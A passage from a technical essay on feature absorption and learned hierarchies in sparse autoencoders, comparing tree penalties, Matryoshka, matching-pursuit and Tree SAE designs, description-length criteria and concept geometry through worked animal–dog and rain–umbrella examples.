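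| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.118) | 1.618 | 2.343 | 2.236 |
| 1 | (0, 1.414) | 1.414 | 2.828 | 2.828 |

Both tree norms reverse the effect of L1 and penalize full absorption more than the correct dictionary. A dog latent that includes the animal direction is longer, and the norms count its value twice.

However, the correct dictionary does not minimize the L2 version. The cost is √(2 − 2δ + 2δ²) for the group {animal, dog} plus √(1 + δ²) for {dog}. The first term is smallest at δ = 0.5 and the second at δ = 0, so their sum is smallest in between, at about δ = 0.31. At that minimum, the animal latent fires for every dog at a reduced strength of 0.69, and the dog atom tilts about 17° towards v.

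The L∞ version of the penalty equals 2√(1 + δ²) for δ ≥ 0, so over that range it is smallest at δ = 0. It is also larger for negative δ than at δ = 0, so minimizing it selects the correct dictionary from the entire family.

That success depends on the two features having the same strength. If the animal strength is 2 and the dog strength is 1, the correct code is (2, 1), which has a penalty of 3. At δ = 0.75 the code is (1.25, 1.25), which has a penalty of only 2.5, because the L∞ penalty is lowest when parent and child values are equal. The tilt disappears only if the parent is never stronger than the child. With Plascencia's strengths, which vary between 1 and 2, the L∞ penalty is lowest at δ ≈ 0.15. This is a much smaller error than full absorption, but more data would not remove it.

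Counting groups avoids this dependence on strength but no longer selects one dictionary. Jenatton and colleagues describe the L∞ norm as a convex stand-in for the number of groups with a non-zero value. For a dog this number is 2 at every δ, since the dog latent belongs to both groups. Absorption therefore no longer lowers the penalty, as it does under L0, and all the exact dictionaries tie. Imposing the ancestor rule itself would exclude only δ = 1.

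The tree norm also changes the codes for a given dictionary. Suppose the atoms are already the absorbed ones, v and (v + r)/√2. For a dog, the animal latent stays at exactly zero under an L1 penalty, but the best code under the L2 tree norm with λ = 0.1 sets it to about 0.24. This happens because the penalty leaves part of the dog vector unreconstructed, and the animal latent can supply some of that part while adding very little to the penalty. So an animal latent that fires for dogs does not prove that the dog atom contains no v.

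### Image patches and text

Jenatton and colleagues first tested the penalty on wavelets, fixed image patterns that form a natural tree from coarse to fine. On 12 standard images with medium noise, the L2 tree norm improved the denoised image by 1.1 decibels over L1, or roughly 20% less squared error.

Next they learned the atoms, using 50,000 image patches of 8 × 8 pixels. They then hid some of the pixels in new patches and reconstructed them. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100:

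| Missing pixels | Ordinary dictionary | Tree dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 |

The tree helped most when the least information was available, as a useful prior should. But in a comparison with 90% of the pixels missing, all 13 tree shapes tested beat an ordinary dictionary of the same size, and they cannot all be the true hierarchy of image patches. The results are therefore weak evidence for any particular hierarchy.

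For text, they learned 13 topics from 1,714 papers from the NIPS machine learning conference. The root topic collected common words such as "the", and lower topics covered areas such as neuroscience and optimisation. The penalty encourages this arrangement because any document that uses a lower topic must also use the root. In a second test, they classified posts from two newsgroups, one on atheism and one on religion. The tree dictionary did about as well as the ordinary sparse one, but a classifier that used all 13,312 words did better than both. The tree's advantage here was that its topics were easier to read.

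### Uniqueness theorems and trees

These experiments do not show whether the tree dictionary is unique, and the available theorems cover little of the question. Under the ancestor rule, every child violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports, so only roots can satisfy it. Peng and colleagues' theorem covers some nested families but does not determine the child's direction.

Garfinkle and Hillar also note that a researcher can certify a learned dictionary as unique by checking that it and its codes satisfy their assumptions. In the example of animals and dogs, the absorbed dictionary would pass this check. It is the only pair of atoms that can reconstruct the data with one active atom at a time, but that limit excludes the correct dictionary.

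*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves a weaker result, which identifies sets of latent variables instead of individual ones. It assumes that the pattern of which latents affect which observed variables is sparse, and that every combination of latent values has positive probability density. Nested features violate the second assumption because, for example, a "dog" feature is never active without the "animal" feature. Sparse codes in general also violate it, since most of their values are exactly zero.

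### Who supplies the tree?

The penalties that favoured the hierarchical dictionary were all calculated on the assumption that the dog latent is below the animal latent in the tree. If the two can be separate roots, the tree norm becomes L1, and the absorbed dictionary's penalty for a dog is 1.414, which is less than the best dictionary's penalty of 2 or 2.30 under the tree. One spare latent outside the tree is enough, since its atom can point along v + r.

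This is true of trees in general if all weights are 1. Each node's group contains the node itself, so the group's norm is at least the node's own value, and the total penalty is at least the L1 norm. For any dictionary and code, a set of separate roots therefore gives a penalty no larger than any tree does. Choosing the tree during training to minimise this penalty would lead to no tree, and to the absorption that L1 favours.

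Lower weights can reverse this, but then the result depends on the choice of weights. If the group {dog} has a weight of 0.3 and the norm is L∞, the correct dictionary has a penalty of 1.3 for a dog, which is lower than the absorbed dictionary's. When rain alone, umbrellas alone and both together each make up 10% of inputs, the same weight would also place umbrellas below rain, even though half of the umbrellas appear without rain. The average penalty is 0.36 with umbrella as a child of rain and 0.40 with two separate roots.

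These methods need a tree chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues assume a known hierarchy and leave learning one from data to future work. Jenatton and colleagues say that dictionary learning provides no mechanism for choosing the tree, and that learned atoms will "self-organize" to match the structure that the penalty imposes. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates this on image patches, where tree-shaped groups produce a tree of atoms and groups made of neighbouring squares on a grid produce a smooth two-dimensional map.

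A hierarchy in the learned atoms is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy in the network. The penalty is more useful when the tree comes from elsewhere, such as a taxonomy of animals, because it can then pick out, at least approximately, the dictionary that fits that taxonomy. A researcher could test whether the right taxonomy predicts held-out activations better than a shuffled one, with the same number of atoms and the same weights. If it did not, the activations would not support choosing its dictionary over the others.

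## Do autoencoders built to learn hierarchies recover them?

A tree penalty requires the researcher to supply the tree. Several newer SAEs are meant to learn the hierarchy from the activations instead. Most of them change training so that switching off the animal latent on inputs about dogs no longer lowers the loss. These changes usually reduce absorption, but some can also make the SAE represent merely correlated features as a hierarchy.

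### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. The latents before the first cut-off must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then those before the second, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from a small term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is the sum of the errors:

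‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the latents before the i-th cut-off.

Suppose the inner level contains only the animal latent, with atom v, and the outer level adds the dog latent. In the family of exact dictionaries, the animal latent fires at 1 − δ for a dog. The inner level then leaves δv + r unreconstructed, so its squared error is 1 + δ². This is 1 for the correct dictionary (δ = 0) and 2 for the absorbed one (δ = 1). Within this family, the inner error is smallest only at δ = 0, whereas neither an L1 penalty nor a limit on active latents singles out that dictionary. Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 to both levels moves the best δ only to about 0.1.

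This protection works only between levels. If the animal and dog latents are both in the inner level, absorption costs nothing extra.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a toy tree of 20 features. It recovered parents and children almost exactly, whereas in an ordinary SAE, parent latents switched off when their children were present. But only the Matryoshka SAE had a controller that steered its sparsity towards the true average L0 of about 1.23, so the nested loss may not explain the whole difference.

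They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, using five levels, the smallest with 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results on the first-letter test and on reconstruction were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the inner levels less weight, the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved, but absorption got worse. On models trained only on chess or Othello, where many features are known from the board, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types.

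### The cost of narrow inner levels

Chanin and colleagues point out that feature hedging occurs at each inner level, because each is in effect a narrow SAE. The animal atom at each inner level therefore tilts towards r.

Hedging and absorption change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so the two faults can cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply the loss of each inner level by a weight β. Setting β = 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and setting β = 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE.

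They tested this on a parent feature present in 25% of inputs, with three children that each appeared in 15% of the parent's inputs. Training started from the correct dictionary. At β = 0.25 the dictionary stayed nearly correct, while much higher values produced hedging and much lower ones produced absorption. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single β worked for all three. The best compromise was about 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

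In one experiment on Gemma-2-2b, SAEs were trained with five levels and ten seeds per setting, and each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which makes the innermost level count about a third as much as the outermost, gave the best results on most tests and still kept absorption low. Higher multiples did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, a result the paper leaves unexplained.

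The balanced version is a practical improvement, but it recovers the parent feature only when two errors happen to be equal. The right weight depends on how often each child feature appears, which nobody knows for a language model. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

### Encoding one feature at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that builds the code in steps:

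1. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the activation vector.
2. Subtract that atom's contribution.
3. Repeat with what is left, called the residual.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just used, so the next atom tends to describe something new. Costa and colleagues want the dictionary to be *conditionally orthogonal*, meaning that atoms on different levels of the hierarchy are perpendicular, but atoms on the same level may overlap. The directions v and r fit this description.

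The algorithm doesn't remove the reward for absorption, though. The correct dictionary takes two steps to reconstruct a dog, one for v and one for r. The fully absorbed dictionary takes one, because its atom along v + r has the largest dot product and matches the dog exactly. The two dictionaries therefore have equal error when two steps are available, but the absorbed one has lower error when other features need those steps. Intermediate dictionaries do worse than both. At δ = 0.5, the algorithm picks the dog atom first and overshoots along r, which leaves a squared error of 0.04 after two steps.

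This may explain why the results conflict. One test used a toy tree adapted from Bussmann and colleagues', with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both levels unless features on the same level were very similar, while ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. But on GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* found more absorption in matching-pursuit SAEs than in TopK ones.

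The Matryoshka SAE kept the toy hierarchy, but the atoms of sibling features pointed partly away from one another. Hedging can produce this pattern. Suppose every animal belongs to one of three equally common species, with perpendicular directions r₁, r₂ and r₃, and let v be the direction for "animal". The best inner atom then points along v plus the average of the three species directions. Each species atom has to add the difference between its own species direction and that average, and any two of these differences have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

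On four vision models, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Costa and colleagues propose the method as a tool suited to one kind of structure, not as a superior SAE.

### Children that need a parent

Two designs build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give each latent of a TopK SAE its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child latents. At most one child can fire per parent, and only when the parent does, so switching off an "animal" parent would also switch off its "dog" child. The loss also includes 0.1 times the reconstruction error from the parents alone, to make the parents useful without their children.

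This protects "animal" only from its own child latents. A spare top-level latent along v + r would reconstruct a dog by itself. That would use no more top-level latents and would cut the parents' own error on dogs from 1 to 0. The design therefore depends on top-level latents being scarce.

On Gemma 2-2B, this SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and it had less absorption. The better reconstruction is to be expected, because a version with about 16,000 parent latents also has about 260,000 child latents. The SAE also responded more consistently to translations. Between the English and French versions of a sentence, the sets of eight strongest latents differed by 8.4 members on average, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE.

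The hierarchies look sensible, but in many of them the children are not kinds of their parent. One parent feature for marriage has children for engagement and divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a child for Stanford. A divorce is not a kind of marriage, so these hierarchies seem to group features by topic at least as much as they capture which features imply others.

*Tree SAE* allows more than two levels and learns which parent each latent belongs to. It combines three mechanisms:

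- **Gating.** A child's value becomes zero whenever its parent is off.
- **Errors at every level.** As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first level must reconstruct the input alone, then the first two together, and so on.
- **Reallocation.** Training periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs have accumulated the most error. A parent with three times the error of another is entitled to about three times as many children.

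For a dog latent placed under "animal", gating rules out full absorption and the level errors favour δ = 0. But a latent can also attach directly to an imaginary root that is always on, and all latents still unused halfway through training are moved there. An absorbing dog latent could therefore form at the root, just as a separate root makes a tree penalty ineffective.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs scored about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. However, they had more dead latents than the other types.

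### When firing together is not enough

Researchers often look for parent and child pairs in a trained SAE by checking whether one latent fires whenever another does. *Tree SAE* gives two examples where this test fails. In the first, a latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Its children under the test included two latents for more specific time words, but also one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent fired weakly on those words too. In the second, a latent with no clear meaning fired on about 20% of all tokens, so the test counted it as the parent of many others.

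*Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition. It trains a linear classifier to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and takes the classifier's direction as the child's true concept. The parent's atom and the child's atom must both be among the five atoms most similar to this direction. The political latent has a much lower score than the two time latents. Tree SAEs contained far more pairs that pass than the other SAEs.

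The condition catches obvious mistakes, but it can also reject a true parent. In the animal and dog example, the classifier that separates dogs from everything else by the widest margin points along r, since other animals contain v too. The correct animal atom is perpendicular to r, so its similarity to the classifier is zero. A more heavily regularised classifier would include some v, so the pair might pass. Whether "animal" counts as the parent of "dog" could therefore depend on how the researcher trained the classifier.

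### A penalty across many inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, reduce absorption without building any levels. They argue that L1 and TopK favour it because they judge each input separately. Their penalty pairs each latent with the one whose atom is most similar, and looks at a whole batch of inputs:

ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖₂ + ‖Zⱼ‖₂)

Zᵢ lists the values of latent i across the batch, and ρ is the cosine similarity of the two atoms, or zero if the similarity is negative. For animals and dogs, the sum in brackets is proportional to 0.72 for the correct dictionary and 0.76 for the absorbed one. The factor ρ² matters more because, like the similarity penalty of Nelson and colleagues, it is zero for the correct dictionary but not for the absorbed one.

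The sum in brackets favours the correct dictionary only if the parent appears often enough without the child. Jin and colleagues found that their version of this condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. On Gemma-2-2b, the penalty reduced absorption in BatchTopK SAEs without harming reconstruction, though Matryoshka SAEs still had less absorption. The penalty works best if the network's parent and child directions are perpendicular.

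### The designs compared

These results come from different models and baselines, so the rows show only how each design did against its own comparison.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Learned | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Sizes of the levels, and their weights if balanced | Which features go in which level, but no links | Far below BatchTopK | Slightly worse than BatchTopK |
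| Matching pursuit | Maximum number of steps | Atoms, but no links | Above TopK on GPT-2 small | Better than TopK |
| SAE within each latent | Two levels, children per parent | What each parent and its children represent | Below TopK | Better than TopK |
| Tree SAE | Number and sizes of levels, one parent per latent | Links between latents | Far below TopK, similar to Matryoshka | Better than TopK and Matryoshka |
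| Penalty across inputs | Strength of the penalty | Atoms, but no links | Below BatchTopK, above Matryoshka | About the same as BatchTopK |

### Scoring a learned hierarchy

A low absorption score on first letters says little about the rest of a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements and a way to measure each without knowing the true hierarchy:

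1. Each latent stands for something a person can understand.
2. A child is more specific than its parent, so the inputs that activate it are more alike.
3. Children of the same parent resemble one another.
4. When a child fires, its parent fires.
5. When both fire, the parent usually fires at least as strongly.
6. When a parent fires, at least one of its children often does too.
7. Among inputs with an active child, the parent fires more strongly when its children do.

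Full absorption violates the fourth requirement. The last requirement is meant to detect a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child gets stronger.

Grandien and colleagues applied these tests to current SAEs trained on visual data. They concluded that the latents generally provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that a good hierarchy is still hard to obtain. Both forms of absorption systematically lowered the quality of the hierarchies.

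The tests are better at detecting absorption than at finding the correct dictionary. Suppose the animal and dog strengths vary independently and uniformly between 1 and 2. Three exact dictionaries would then get these scores:

| δ | Dogs with the animal latent on | Dogs with the animal latent at least as strong as the dog latent | Correlation between the two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (partly absorbed) | 100% | 5% | about −0.4 |
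| 0 (correct) | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 100% | 95% | about 0.4 |

The scores keep rising past the correct dictionary because negative δ makes the animal latent fire more strongly for dogs. Hedging has a similar effect. The fifth and seventh requirements describe a hierarchy that is convenient to use, but a network may store its features differently.

### A hierarchy made from rain and umbrellas

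A method that identifies hierarchies should also find none when there is none. We could test this with the earlier rain and umbrella example, where neither feature implies the other, and rain alone, umbrellas alone and both together each make up 10% of inputs. We would train a Matryoshka SAE without an offset, allowing two active latents per input. It would have one latent in the inner level and two more in the outer level.

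If the inner latent represents rain, the inner level has an error of 1 on every input with an umbrella, which averages 0.2. An inner atom halfway between rain and umbrellas lowers this to 0.1, the lowest possible value. The two outer latents can then represent "rain rather than umbrella" and "umbrella rather than rain", which makes the full reconstruction exact:

| Input | Halfway latent | "Rain rather than umbrella" | "Umbrella rather than rain" |
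|---|---|---|---|
| Rain alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Umbrella alone | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

This dictionary minimises the Matryoshka loss, and a one-step encoder can compute its codes. It looks like a perfect hierarchy because each outer latent fires only when the inner one does. It also satisfies the gating rule of *Tree SAE*, whose level errors have the same minimum here. A researcher would see a general "wet weather" latent with two special cases, although the data came from two separate features. If the inner level had room for two latents, the SAE could represent rain and umbrellas separately, and the hierarchy would disappear.

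The hierarchy these designs find therefore depends on the number and size of their levels as well as on the activations. The designs can still be the right choice when the features really are nested, as the toy trees show, and they are clearly better than an ordinary SAE at reducing absorption.

### Do different designs find the same tree?

If a hierarchy is a property of the network, different autoencoder designs should find the same parent-child links between latents. No one seems to have tested this directly. One could train each design with several seeds on the same activations, match the latents across runs, and check whether more links recur than would if they were shuffled at random. Training on artificial data without a hierarchy would show how many false links each design produces.

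Hierarchies learned by different methods will probably agree only partially. Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs learned different atoms from the same toy tree. In *Tree SAE*, the built-in links passed the two-part test slightly more often than links inferred from firing patterns in the same SAE, so even one SAE can yield two sets of links. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) trains a series of SAEs jointly with the links between them and reports meaningful hierarchies in several language models, but this doesn't rule out other meaningful hierarchies.

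Some designs cannot recover the same hierarchy when a latent has several parents, because they differ on whether to allow more than one. Bussmann and colleagues traced latents across ordinary SAEs of increasing size and found that many had several plausible parents, but kept only the closest one to make their diagram readable. Grandien and colleagues allow several parents in their definition of a hierarchy. Tree SAE and the SAE of Muchane and colleagues give each child exactly one parent, so a latent for the name "Lily" could belong under female names or flowers, but not both.

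## Can description length or geometry choose between the candidates?

The hierarchy that an autoencoder learns depends partly on how many levels its designer gave it. Two other criteria don't require levels or a tree. One is the number of bits needed to encode the activations using each dictionary, and the other is the angles between atoms.

### Counting bits

Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best explanation is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies this principle to SAEs. The sender transmits the decoder once, then one code per activation vector. The receiver uses the decoder and each code to rebuild the vector to within an agreed error. With enough data, the codes make up almost all the bits sent.

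A rough upper limit on the cost of one vector is

L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits

Encoding each active latent takes B bits for its value and log₂ m bits to identify it among the m latents. A wider dictionary usually lowers L0 but increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent, so extra width can stop reducing description length while still reducing a sparsity penalty.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2 small. An SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits per token at B = 7 bits per value. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A third method uses a dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. They put its cost at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only 2,006: 1,999 to name the atom and 7 for its value. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, but the comparison favors it because it explains only 93% of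 the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

Their experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of many widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, rounded the code values to about 5 bits, and computed each SAE's description length. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with a low L0 learned atoms that looked like whole digits from the data. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

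Strokes are a sensible answer, but the experiment used one small data set, and the researchers judged the atoms by eye. They also chose among SAEs of different widths, whereas absorption requires a choice between dictionaries of the same size.

### The bits for animals and dogs

If a latent fires on a share p of inputs, saying whether it fires takes on average at least

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

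In the correct dictionary, the animal latent fires on 25% of inputs and the dog latent on 5%. Coding them separately takes 0.811 + 0.286 = 1.098 bits per input. In the absorbed dictionary, the animal latent fires on only 20% of inputs, and coding takes 0.722 + 0.286 = 1.008 bits. The absorbed dictionary therefore has the shorter code, just as it has the lower L1 and L0 penalties.

Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss the same situation with animals and birds, and propose a better code for the hierarchy. The sender transmits the animal latent first, and the other latent only if the animal latent is on. In the dog example, this takes 0.811 + 0.25 × 0.722 = 0.992 bits, less than the 1.008 bits for the absorbed pair. They conclude that the hierarchical version always has the shorter description.

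However, this comparison uses the more efficient code for only one of the dictionaries. The absorbed latents never fire together, so a sender who knows this can skip the dog latent whenever the animal latent is on. The average code length is then 0.722 + 0.8 × 0.337 = 0.992 bits, exactly the same as for the other dictionary. Both dictionaries distinguish the same three kinds of input (no animal, another animal, a dog), and the entropy of that distribution is 0.992 bits, so no code can have a shorter average length.

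| Dictionary | Each latent coded separately | Best joint code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (δ = 0) | 1.098 | 0.992 |
| Partly absorbed (δ = 0.5) | 1.278 | 0.992 |
| Absorbed (δ = 1) | 1.008 | 0.992 |

The middle row includes the bits needed to encode the strength of the animal latent, which is 0.5 for dogs and 1 for other animals. In the other two rows, each latent has only one non-zero value, so encoding its strength takes no extra bits.

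The criterion therefore depends on which codes it allows. One argument for coding each latent separately is that Ayonrinde and colleagues want people to be able to understand each latent without looking at the others. But they also count a tree of latents as understandable, and it is hard to see why a code should be allowed to use the rule "dog only if animal" but not "dog only if no other animal".

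When latents are coded separately, which dictionary has the shorter description also depends on the choice of text. If 80% of inputs mentioned an animal and 5% a dog, the correct animal latent would take 0.722 bits to encode and the absorbed one, firing on 75%, would take 0.811. The correct dictionary would then have the shorter description.

Similarly, Ayonrinde and colleagues show that adding a combination atom for "A and B" always lowers L0 but shortens the description only if A and B are correlated strongly enough. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear on 20% of inputs. If they are independent, two separate latents take 1.444 bits, while three exclusive latents (rain only, umbrellas only, both) take 1.511, so the combination atom lengthens the description. If they appear together on 10% of inputs, as in the earlier example, the two latents still take 1.444 bits but the three take only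 1.407, so the combination atom shortens it. A code that used the correlation directly would need only 1.357 bits with either dictionary.

### Strengths and atoms also cost bits

These totals leave out variation in feature strength, which can change the result. Suppose the animal and dog strengths vary independently and uniformly between 1 and 2, and the sender rounds every code value to the same fine step. Full absorption is then no longer exact. With separate codes, δ = 0.5 takes about 0.15 more bits per input than δ = 0, mostly because subtracting half the dog strength spreads out the values of the animal latent. Negative δ also spreads them out, so the correct dictionary has the shortest description among the exact ones.

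This is the most promising use of description length here, but it assumes the two strengths are independent. If dogs with a strong dog feature also tended to have a strong animal feature, mixing some of v into the dog atom could shorten the code. Nobody knows how these strengths vary together in a language model.

Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary does little to penalize extra atoms for common combinations. At 8 bits per entry, one atom for Pythia-70M takes 4,096 bits. The combination atom for rain and umbrellas saves 0.037 bits per input, so it recovers those bits after about 110,000 inputs, and SAE training sets are typically thousands of times larger.

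Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length only to choose among trained SAEs, but suggested adding it to the training loss. They also proposed the parent-child gating that both Muchane and colleagues and *Tree SAE* later built into SAEs, though neither design minimises description length.

### Hierarchies at right angles

Geometry offers a different reason to prefer δ = 0. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that a parent concept's vector should be perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. In the animal and dog example, the parent's vector is v and the child's is v + r, so the difference is r. The dog atom r + δv has cosine similarity δ/√(1 + δ²) with v, so the two are perpendicular only when δ = 0.

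Their argument concerns the last step of a language model. The model takes the dot product of its final activation vector with a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's *unembedding*, and turns the results into probabilities. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A vector represents "animal" only if adding it to the activations makes animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. If it favoured "dog" over "cat", it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".
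2. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero.
3. They set the length of the animal vector so that the shared dot product equals its squared length.
4. Suppose, as a simple case, that the dog vector is an average of the vectors for dog words. Those are all animal words, so the dog vector's dot product with the animal vector is also the animal vector's squared length. Subtracting the animal vector from the dog vector leaves something perpendicular to the animal vector.

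They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 groups of nouns from WordNet. They estimated a vector for each group from its words' unembeddings. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to zero.

They also checked the effect of adding the vector from "plant" to "animal". It raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 over word pairs. These shifts depend only on the word vectors, not on the text, so the result is another measurement of the vectors' geometry more than a test of the model's behaviour.

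Park and colleagues write that SAE atoms for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would overlap heavily, while atoms for "animal" and for what distinguishes mammals or birds from animals in general would be cleanly separated and just as easy to interpret.

### Perpendicular under which inner product?

Angles depend on the choice of inner product. If we stretch the space of unembeddings in any direction and apply the inverse stretch to the activations, every dot product between the two stays the same. The model's output probabilities therefore do not determine which directions are perpendicular. For every δ, including δ = 1 (full absorption), some inner product makes r + δv perpendicular to v.

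Park and colleagues choose the inner product by a principle: concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, should be perpendicular. In practice they estimate it by *whitening*, which rescales the unembeddings so that they vary equally in all directions:

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Here γ(y) is the unembedding of token y and C is the covariance matrix of all the unembeddings. For two atoms p and q of an SAE on the final layer, the corresponding inner product is pᵀCq instead of the usual pᵀq. SAE training measures error with the usual inner product, so atoms that are perpendicular under it need not be perpendicular under Park and colleagues' inner product.

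Whitening the vocabulary makes sense only at the final layer, but most of the SAEs in this debate are trained on inner layers. Park and colleagues call the geometry of those layers an important open question.

### Would any categories look perpendicular?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, repeats the plots with categories that should not form such a hierarchy. Joy and sadness looked perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point away from each other. Categories made of random objects also looked perpendicular, as did animal categories in an untrained model with random unembeddings.

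The critique gives two reasons. First, whitening can make all token vectors perpendicular to one another if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, and the theorem then holds for any invented hierarchy. This works if a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, but the critique's own example uses their sum, for which the parent-child relation fails. Gemma-2B has only 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so the result is not exact there. The second reason is that random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular even without whitening.

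However, high dimension alone cannot explain the parent-child result. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference of the two vectors would be −0.71. In a reply on LessWrong, Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a new baseline with randomly chosen parents, where the cosine was far from zero. For joy and sadness, Park found a cosine of 0.68 between "sadness" and the difference of the two vectors, so that pair does not have the parent-child geometry.

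In another baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the words, and the parent vectors were still perpendicular to the differences between child and parent vectors. This happens because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. For any set of vectors, the differences from their average have an average dot product of exactly zero with that average. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The real unembeddings stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of around −0.2. This is reasonable evidence that the meanings of the words matter, but it doesn't show why.

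Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute this geometry to word co-occurrence. Words that are close in WordNet's tree appear near each other in text more often, and this excess co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. They prove that word vectors built from such statistics separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones. Gemma's unembeddings show the same pattern, with or without whitening.

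Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also approximately reproduce Park and colleagues' result, but the angles are not exactly right angles even without noise. For the curve fitted to organisms, for example, the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish" has a cosine of about −0.04 with the difference between "bird" and that average. If this explanation is right, perpendicular atoms are a good approximation to how models arrange word meanings, but there is no reason to expect δ to be exactly zero.

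Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested inner layers in a different way. They learned linear maps from a child's representation to its parent's, such as from Osaka to Japan, in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the subject, even in branches of the tree left out of training. Editing the activations along the resulting directions switched the model's answer to a chosen parent in 35% to 67% of cases. Inner layers therefore contain usable information about parents, but Sakata and colleagues did not test for orthogonality. Their results are compatible with every dictionary in the δ family, because all of these dictionaries span the same plane.

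### What perpendicular atoms would select

Exactly one line in the plane of v and r is perpendicular to v, so the criterion always gives a single answer, even if the network's true dog direction is not perpendicular to its animal direction. The answer also depends on how we define the animal direction. If we use the average over all animal inputs, v + 0.2r, the perpendicular dog atom is r − 0.2v, so the criterion gives δ = −0.2.

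A researcher must also know which atoms to test. Costa and colleagues' conditional orthogonality criterion would not rule out the absorbed dictionary, because its animal and dog latents look like exclusive siblings, which the criterion allows to overlap. Rejecting this dictionary requires already knowing that dogs are animals. Nelson and colleagues' similarity penalty does not require a known hierarchy, but it could also push apart siblings that really are similar.

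Perpendicular atoms don't prove that there is a hierarchy either. In the false hierarchy that a Matryoshka SAE can learn from rain and umbrellas, the "wet weather" atom is perpendicular to both of its supposed children.

### Natural latents

Another approach asks which variables any good model of the same data would have to share. Levine raises the question of whether two models that predict identically must have concepts that translate into each other, and presents natural latents as a first answer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions on a variable that are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee such a translation. For two observations, the conditions are roughly these:

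- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, one observation tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the variable from either observation alone.

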